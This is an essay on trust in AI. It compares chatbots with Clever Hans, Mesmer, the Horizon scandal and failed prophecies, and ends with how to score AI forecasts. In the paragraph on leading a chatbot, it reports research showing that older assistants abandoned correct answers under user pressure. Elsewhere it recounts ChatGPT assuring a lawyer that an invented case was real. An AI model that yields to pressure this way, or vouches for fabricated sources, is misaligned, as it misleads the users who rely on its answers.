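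*Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, MIT and UCLA gave people problems with fractions. Half had an assistant based on GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. After about ten minutes with the assistant, this group solved about 20% fewer of those three problems than people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped problems twice as often.

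The headline's "impairs brain performance" goes too far, because people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. Those who worked alone had just had ten minutes of practice, and those who used the assistant may have been less willing to try after losing it without warning. The extra skipping fits this loss of willingness. People who had asked only for hints did as well as those who had worked alone, but they had chosen to use the assistant that way, so they may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with.

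Tests given after a longer delay provide stronger evidence about learning. Lobentanzer cites a randomised trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for students who hadn't. *Vibe Coding* cites a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, in which junior engineers using AI finished slightly faster but understood much less of the work afterwards.

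Losing a skill to a tool isn't always harmful, as calculators show, but it is when the organisation relies on that skill to catch the tool's mistakes. In both radiology experiments, the most experienced readers were least swayed by wrong suggestions. A firm that lets its juniors skip the work that builds such experience will have fewer people able to review the AI in ten years, although the AI may need less reviewing by then.

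### Invented cases and a partial refund

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the reply that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca was the brief's named reviewer and vouched for it to the court by signing it, but he hadn't read the cases. Both men kept defending the cases after the other side couldn't find them. The judge weighed this heavily against them and imposed a $5,000 fine. He did not object to lawyers using AI as such.

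Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions about such filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, who have no firm to check their work, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The total is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses any that nobody noticed. But courts handle an enormous number of filings, and Charlotin himself doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He credits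 better AI tools for most of the decline, though some of the recent drop may be due to the time it takes for courts to rule and for him to find the rulings.

The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside, or conceded points that the client could have fought. A clerk can discover in seconds that a cited case doesn't exist, but only a lawyer who knows the client's case can recognise a needless concession. Specialist tools need checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering, though those systems are now old.

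Blanchard and colleagues point out that courts treat these errors as the lawyer's failure to verify. One judge, quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of what the lawyer asked for. An invented citation doesn't make the client's case wrong, but the opposing side and the court have to spend time and money checking.

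Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms, made the same kind of mistake in a report for the Australian government. The employment department paid about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book that didn't exist, supposedly by a law professor he knew of and on a subject outside her field. The report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

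In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the team had used GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a footnote is false. But readers rely on a consultant's references to judge whether the conclusions are sound, and the department was paying partly for the assurance of Deloitte's name. Neither organisation caught the errors, and an outsider found them because he happened to know the field.

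### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Organisations trusted computers too much before generative AI, with far worse results. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed, but software faults caused many of these shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted around 700 of them. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or savings repaying money that had never been missing.

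When sub-postmasters called the helpline about unexplained losses, staff told many of them that nobody else was having problems. Each had to weigh their own memory against a system that apparently worked for everyone else, and some came to doubt themselves or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The Post Office could see complaints from across the country, but it kept treating them as separate cases of theft or carelessness.

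Horizon worked most of the time, but that was poor evidence that any one accused person had stolen. Suppose it had created a serious false shortfall in only 1 branch in 1,000 each year. In a network of 12,000 branches, 12 innocent people a year would have faced an accusation. If 12 others had been stealing, half of the accused would have been innocent, even though the system was right about 99.9% of branches.

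English law made it harder for the accused sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record used to have to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999, just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant could produce such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

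A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, challenged Horizon in the High Court. In 2019 the judge found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption that computers work correctly was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it without forcing prosecutors to prove that every phone that had stored a text message was working properly.

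## Experts and devices believed before they were tested

The courts that convicted sub-postmasters had no practical way to test Horizon themselves, so they relied on people who said it worked. Most of us rely on others in the same way for most of what we believe. Trusting a source we can't check is often sensible, but it has also led people to believe in a universal cure, a horse that did arithmetic and a bomb detector with nothing inside it.

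### When trusting an expert is reasonable

Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody can avoid relying on experts. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer but doesn't have the evidence himself. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. Experts depend on each other too. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on doing so about everything would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

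Hardwig defends trust in experts only when the layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has done the necessary work. Any chain of people relying on each other must also end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot can be a link in such a chain when it passes on what researchers found. When ChatGPT invented court cases for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, nobody in the chain had evidence for them. Hardwig also admits that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks, because exposing the others takes knowledge that laypeople lack.

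Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, and a chatbot user has some of each:

| Goldman's evidence | What a chatbot user usually has |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | As many as the user asks for, all well written |
| Agreement from other experts | Answers from other chatbots, which may share the same mistakes |
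| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Exam results and test scores for some tasks |
| The experts' interests and biases | The knowledge that a company profits from use of the product |
| The experts' track records | Published error rates for some tasks, and the user's own experience where answers can be checked |

Goldman thinks a quick, smooth reply may suggest that an expert has mastered the subject, but he warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce one without that mastery. Chatbots can also reply quickly and smoothly without it. He cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs as evidence that experts' interests may bias their conclusions. Of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies.

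Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts copy each other. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts believing it. Learning that both believe it multiplies the odds that it is true by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X\text{ and }H)}{P(Y\mid X\text{ and not }H)}$$

Suppose one expert believes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so that his belief in a claim triples the odds that it is true. If an independent expert with the same record also believes the claim, the odds triple again. A follower who believes whatever the first expert believes leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman points out that the same is true of a follower who copies the expert only 40% of the time, if he copies false beliefs as readily as true ones. When two chatbots trained on much of the same text agree, the second probably adds more evidence than the follower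 would but less than the independent expert.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for choosing between experts. Laypeople can use them because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2000 most people couldn't have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see whether a repair worked. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about such choices and argues for giving up the problem as Goldman poses it. But a chatbot user is often better placed than Goldman's typical layperson, a juror who can't look up the witnesses' past results.

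### Mesmer's invisible fluid

Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician who moved to Paris in 1778, claimed that an invisible fluid, which he called animal magnetism, ran through all living things. He said that disturbances in its flow caused every disease, and that he could cure them all by redirecting it with his hands or an iron rod. Patients, joined by a cord, sat around a wooden tub with iron rods sticking out of it while somebody played the piano. Some wept, coughed or went into convulsions, and reports of astonishing cures spread through the city.

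The main documents, translated by Donaldson (2014) in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, show that Mesmer asked for a test in 1780. He proposed choosing 24 patients and drawing lots to decide which 12 he would treat, while the rest got ordinary medicine. The Paris medical faculty refused without examining his method, and threatened to strike off Charles Deslon, the member who had presented the proposal. The faculty was right about Mesmer's supposed magnetic fluid but had no evidence for its decision. Better results for Mesmer's patients wouldn't have settled the matter, because ordinary medicine then included a good deal of bleeding and purging, and patients given no treatment might also have done better.

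In 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission whose members included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Mesmer wouldn't let anyone examine his methods, so the commissioners worked with Deslon. They declined to judge the treatment by its cures, because many patients recover without any treatment. Lavoisier planned to separate the effects of the fluid from those of the patient's imagination. The commissioners would magnetise people without their knowledge, and persuade people that they were being magnetised when they weren't.

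In an orchard at Franklin's house, Deslon magnetised one tree, and the commissioners led a blindfolded boy of about 12 to several others. He lost consciousness at the fourth, far from the magnetised one. A woman who had previously reacted strongly to magnetism fell into convulsions when presented with an ordinary porcelain cup, then drank calmly from the magnetised one. A linen worker had a crisis within three minutes when she wrongly believed that Deslon was magnetising her. Later a commissioner magnetised her through a paper screen for half an hour without her knowledge, and she chatted cheerfully throughout.

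The commission found no evidence that the fluid existed. It accepted that the convulsions were real, but attributed them to touch, imagination and imitation. Mesmer replied that the commissioners had tested Deslon's method and not his, an objection they had predicted in their report. He was still publicly discredited. The article *1784* treats the commission as a step towards a more scientific approach to hypnosis.

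### A horse that did arithmetic

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to read, tell the time and pick out the wrong note in a chord. Some educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

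People had decent reasons to believe that Hans could think. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans answered strangers correctly when his owner was away. Carl Georg Schillings, a zoologist and explorer, arrived as a sceptic, got correct answers himself, and soon brought new guests every day. In September a group of 13 people, including a circus manager, watched for signals and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who belonged to the group, explains in his introduction to Pfungst (1911), *Clever Hans*, that they had asked only whether anyone was using tricks. Many people took the group's report to mean that Hans could think.

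Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran the tests that settled the question. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
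| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst next put large blinders on the horse. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Questioners were unknowingly making tiny movements when the taps reached the right number. Hans was good at spotting these movements, and had learned to stop tapping when he saw them to get a piece of bread or carrot.

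Schillings gave up his belief that Hans could reason. Von Osten was furious with the horse when it first failed in blinders, but by the next day he believed in it as firmly as ever. He already attributed such failures to Hans sensing a questioner's ignorance and losing respect for him. He banned further experiments and went on with the shows. Spectators who had been told about the movements looked for them, saw none and declared that the explanation must be wrong. Other horses followed, and Skeptical Inquirer (2013) pictures one of them, Zarif, at a lesson.

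### A lecture with no content

In a 1973 study described by Armstrong (1980), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly gave an actor an invented biography and had him lecture as "Dr. Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The talk was full of contradictions, meaningless words and irrelevant jokes. His 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, found it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense. He looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and they probably knew little about game theory. According to Education Week (2014), the researchers concluded that students' satisfaction might be little more than "the illusion of having learned".

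That conclusion went beyond the experiment, because every audience heard nonsense and none rated a good lecture for comparison. A later experiment with 207 students, whose abstract Discover reprints, varied both the content and the delivery. Students scored higher on a test when the lecture had more content, and also when the delivery was livelier. But when the delivery was lively, they rated lectures with little content about as highly as those with more.

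*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) reports that new groups of students who watched the original video also rated it highly, but did not claim to have learned anything when asked directly. By then, other writers had cited the 1973 study hundreds of times, and opponents of student ratings had used it as proof that such ratings are invalid. Many readers had concluded more from the study than it showed.

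### Words from the wrong person

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, popularised it in the United States from about 1990. People whom doctors had judged severely intellectually disabled suddenly seemed to be writing fluent sentences, sometimes poetry. Parents wanted to believe it. The facilitators believed it too, because they didn't feel themselves choosing the letters.

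Some of the messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and authorities took children from their homes. In one such case in Maine, in 1992, the speech specialist Howard Shane tested a teenage girl and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, by showing each of them pictures that the other couldn't see. When the pictures differed, the typed answers named what Boynton had seen. The following year Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a similar test of 12 people with autism and nine facilitators. None of the 12 named a picture that the facilitator hadn't also been shown.

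Boynton stopped using the method and later campaigned against it. Other supporters said that tests made the typists anxious, or that doubting the typists was insulting and destroyed their confidence. Von Osten had said much the same about Hans. The method is still used, and in some newer versions the helper holds the letter board instead of the typist's hand.

These tests showed that the words came from the facilitators, but the people whose hands they held may still have had something to say. Some nonspeaking people do communicate with devices that they operate alone, and one of the worst effects of the method was that it could keep a person from getting such a device.

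### A bomb detector with nothing inside

James McCormick, a British businessman, sold the ADE 651 as a detector that could find explosives hundreds of metres away. It was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle, with no battery. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on the devices and used them at checkpoints all over Baghdad.

The antenna swings when the operator's hand tilts slightly, much as a dowsing rod does, so a guard who suspected a driver could make it point without meaning to. Daily use wouldn't have exposed the problem quickly. Suppose 1 car in 10,000 carries a bomb and the antenna points at 1 car in 20 at random. Out of 10,000 cars, the guards wave through about 9,500, and nearly all of them are safe. They search the other 500, usually find nothing, and can blame the false alarms on perfume or dental fillings. The bomb gets through 95% of the time, and the guards may never learn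 which checkpoint it passed.

In 2009 two New York Times employees, both licensed to carry firearms, drove through nine checkpoints that used the device with two rifles and ammunition in the car. None of the guards found them. Similar devices did equally badly in blind tests. In Thailand in 2010, operators of one called the GT200 had to say which of four boxes held explosives, and they were right 4 times out of 20, where guessing would average 5.

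A London jury convicted McCormick of fraud in 2013, and the judge sentenced him to ten years. He had modelled the device on a novelty golf-ball finder, so unlike von Osten, he can't have been sincere. The Iraqi general who had defended the purchases went to prison for corruption. Even so, the devices stayed in use at Baghdad checkpoints until 2016, when the prime minister ordered their withdrawal after a bombing that killed about 300 people.

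### Where AI resembles these cases

In all of these cases belief rested on impressions or testimony. In four of them, the argument ended when testers hid a key fact from the people involved. Mesmer's patients weren't told whether anyone was treating them, Hans's questioners didn't know the answer, facilitators couldn't see the picture, and the men with the antennas didn't know which box was the right one. The Dr Fox experiment was different because it tested the audience. Looking for cheats didn't work nearly as well. The group that watched von Osten for tricks was correct that there weren't any, but it missed how Hans was getting his answers.

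Many AI systems have passed tests of this kind. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked competitors to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Nobody can leak an answer through a facial expression. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold got a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. New mathematics is an even stricter version of Pfungst's test, because nobody has the answer beforehand. Claude and Levent Alpöge found the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer checked every step. Mesmer, Hans, facilitated communication and the ADE 651 had no comparable successes.

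People can still lead a chatbot to the answer they expect without noticing. When the horse Clever Hans made a mistake, he could nearly always correct it if someone asked him how far off he was. A user who expects a certain answer and keeps asking "Are you sure?" until it appears is doing something very similar. Sharma and colleagues found that older assistants often abandoned correct answers under this kind of pressure. The user then mistakes his own opinion for a second one. This can't happen if he doesn't know the answer and hasn't hinted at one, although the chatbot may still be wrong for other reasons.

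A test can also leave in the clue it was supposed to remove. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that recognised horses in photographs and found that it relied on a source tag printed in the corner of many of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program identified a horse. It had done well on new photographs because they came from the same collection and had the same tags. The researchers called such programs "Clever Hans" predictors. This is a good reason to ask how closely a test resembles the intended use. Epic's sepsis model raises the same worry in medicine, because it did much worse when outside researchers tested it than in the company's own figures.

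The comparison fits best when people use a tool for something nobody has tested. A company may know that a model does well on medical exams but not know how often it gives the company's own customers the wrong refund policy. If managers trust the refund answers because the model sounds knowledgeable and staff like it, they are relying on the kind of evidence that von Osten's visitors had. The model may well be excellent at the job, though, and a manager who rejects it without examining it is acting as the Paris medical faculty did.

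When AI disappoints a user, enthusiasts often say that the user wrote a bad prompt or tried an old model. Unlike von Osten's claim that his horse Hans lost respect for ignorant people, this is frequently true, and anyone can check by running the same questions again with a better prompt or a newer model. The excuse resembles von Osten's only if people keep making it after the new attempt has failed too.

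### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than stories like these suggest. On his account, we compare what we hear with what we already believe, weigh the arguments, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and means well. When the signs are unclear, we usually err by rejecting good information. Most propaganda and advertising therefore persuades few people. Mercier adds that many false beliefs that spread have little effect on what people do. Many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was a front for child abuse, but hardly any acted as if children were in danger.

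The stories are also a biased sample. Nobody writes a book about a horse that failed to convince anyone.

Several of the cases fit Mercier's account fairly well. Schillings doubted Hans until he questioned the horse himself, and he changed his mind again when Pfungst's tests contradicted his conclusion. The students who watched Dr Fox in the replication enjoyed the lecture but didn't believe it had taught them anything. Some Iraqi guards told reporters they knew the ADE 651 didn't work and were using it because they had orders to.

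Facilitated communication is much harder for Mercier to explain. Parents rearranged their lives around it, and officials broke up families because of it, so belief in it certainly affected behaviour. Mercier could reply that the believers weren't credulous, because they saw fluent sentences appear on a page and the facilitators were trained, kind and obviously sincere. That seems right, but it means people can use all of Mercier's checks properly and still be disastrously wrong. The checks work well against liars and incompetents but poorly against an honest person who doesn't know where the words are coming from.

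Chatbots pass the same checks for a different reason. A chatbot gives arguments, shows no personal motive to deceive, and is competent at many things, so a sensible person may trust it on a task it does badly. The checks still offer some protection. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students resisted some of an adviser's false claims but accepted many others.

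## Prophets, failed predictions and forecasts about AI

Executives, scientists and critics all make claims about the future of AI, and their opponents often compare them with prophets. Unlike Mesmer's fluid, which Franklin's commissioners could test in an orchard, a claim about 2028 can't be tested until 2028. Before then, people can judge it only by the forecaster's reasons and past record, and forecasters can often make a bad record look better than it is.

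### How a prediction survives failure

Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested seven oracles to choose an adviser before going to war with Persia. On the hundredth day after leaving, his messengers asked each oracle what the king was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, and the priestess at Delphi described the smell. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia, and the priestess answered that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

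A heavy defeat for either side would have confirmed the oracle's ambiguous answer. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and the story is too neat to trust as history. But Croesus made a common mistake in it when he tested the oracle by having it describe what was happening in a distant kitchen, then relied on it to predict a war.

A prediction with no date can never be proved wrong, because it could still come true later. Suppose the stock market crashes in one year out of ten, at random. A newsletter writer who predicts a crash without saying when has a 65% chance of being able to claim a success within ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if he knows nothing about markets. But a warning can be useful without an exact date. The US Geological Survey can't say when the next big earthquake will hit the San Francisco Bay Area, but it estimated a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater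 there between 2014 and 2043.

If a prediction does have a date, believers can move it. William Miller, a Baptist farmer in New York State, calculated the time of Christ's return from a passage about 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel. He took the days as years, counted from 457 BC, and arrived at 1843, or more exactly the year ending on 21 March 1844. When that day passed he wrote, "I confess my error, and acknowledge my disappointment", but he still thought the return was near. One correction to the arithmetic was sound, because there was no year 0 and 2,300 years from 457 BC therefore end in 1844. His followers, the Millerites, settled on 22 October 1844, and some farmers left their crops in the fields.

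Nothing happened that day, and the movement broke up. One small group decided that the date was right but that they had misunderstood what would happen. They came to believe that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven on 22 October, a claim nobody on earth can check. This reinterpretation became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

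### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter discussed the Millerites in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), but their main case was a group they had joined under cover. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space were sending her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. According to the book, when no saucers came, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned reporters away then rang the newspapers.

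This explanation became the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can relieve the discomfort by admitting that he was wrong, which is painful, or by finding a reason to go on believing. Believing is easier if others agree with him, so he tries to recruit them.

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. The book's theory depends on the group having recruited little before the prophecy failed and a lot afterwards. But the researchers' notes from before the failure describe "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" when five teenage boys visited. The book says that apparently none of the more than fifty editors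 and publishers who received the group's first announcement printed it, but Kelly found it in a magazine. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who came to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of the period of little recruiting. Yet when she spent an hour and a half explaining them to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, the book presents it as a typical example of the group's recruiting.

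The researchers also influenced the events they were supposed to be observing. Martin's group took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, her most important follower, went after him and, at Riecken's request, gave a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

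Part of Kelly's evidence that the believers gave up the prophecy is strong. The group soon dissolved, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends or describes the prediction. His evidence that Martin recanted is weaker. She told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly takes these remarks as backing down, but they also resemble the Adventists' solution, which was to say that the event had happened somewhere out of sight. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly replies that by the book's own standard, only continued belief in Martin's particular prophecy counts.

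Other researchers mostly didn't find what Festinger's team reported. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that didn't start recruiting after its apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost conviction, and two studies in which failed predictions harmed recruitment by Jehovah's Witnesses. He also points out that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to study than those that disappear; the Adventists, for example, are famous partly because they still exist.

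Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many experiments, so the theory doesn't depend only on Martin's group. In one common type, students write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt to repeat this in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 people. Students who argued for higher tuition fees did become more favourable to them, but having a choice made no difference. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reprint of a Psychology Today post, supporters of the theory object that even the students without a choice felt moderately free. They add that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify after a failure, or that it would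 last. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little support to the popular lesson that failed predictions strengthen belief.

A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, joked that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team fits its own theory better than Martin did, because the team's prediction failed and it then went out and won converts. The comparison holds only if the three men still believed what they wrote, but Kelly says they knew it was false, which would mean they were misleading people.

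### Tetlock's political experts

Secular experts also explain away their failures, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a study of political forecasting that ran for almost 20 years. Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, for instance that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, and asked for a likelihood from 0 to 10 for each, according to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*. The study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to Big Think. When Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), readers mostly remembered his comparison of the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give each outcome a one-third chance.

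Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was how overconfident the experts were. He borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who explains everything with one big idea, and "fox", for someone who combines many small ideas and changes their mind more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts.

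The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on experts because he left out questions they would have found easy. An expert who can't predict the result of a close election would still do far better than random guessing at predicting which countries will hold elections.

When their forecasts failed, the experts Tetlock studied said that they had only got the timing wrong, that the event had nearly happened, or that nobody could have foreseen the shock that prevented it. These excuses are sometimes true, but they are easier to judge when forecasters state probabilities in advance. If someone repeatedly says "90%" and is wrong half the time, bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

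### Forecasts about AI that failed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do, but in 1985 they were not. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to modern AI, told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists, and following his advice would have worsened the shortage of them. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's experts made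 the same excuse about timing, but it may be reasonable here, because AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan and radiologists also do other work.

Sceptics' predictions about AI have failed just as badly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", a board game much harder for computers than chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion in 1996, he said, "I used to think chess required thought." Changing his mind about chess was a fair response to the evidence, but a critic who decides after every success that the task didn't require thought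 will never have to admit that a machine can think.

Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups, including his own, with what happened:

| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
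| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

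Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Superforecasters have outstanding records at predicting political events, but they and the general public underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd says people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts missed partly because he expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace. Like Tetlock's experts, he would have done better by simply extending the recent trend.

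The same improvement in the models probably caused most of these misses, so they aren't independent, and 18 months is a short record. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. The results are good evidence that AI forecasts aren't always hype, but they don't show that the next bold forecast will come true.

### How to score a forecast

The AI forecast that gets the most attention is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November 2026, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

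Anyone can score a forecast that has a defined event, a date and a probability. The usual method is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2$$

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg will score (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225 if it doesn't. Someone who says "50%" gets 0.25 either way. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, so he scored (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649. A forecast made with certainty scores either 0 or 1, and Miller, who was certain about 1843, scored 1, the worst possible.

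The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, the average score of someone who says p is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when p equals q. If the true chance is 65%, a forecaster who says "65%" will average 0.2275. One who says "95%" to sound more impressive will average 0.3175, which is worse than always saying "50%". Television producers and conference organisers may well prefer the more confident forecaster despite the worse score.

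A single forecast's score depends heavily on luck, so calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. If Minimal AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, that won't refute Legg's forecast, because he gave that outcome a 35% chance. He has been consistent on this question. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

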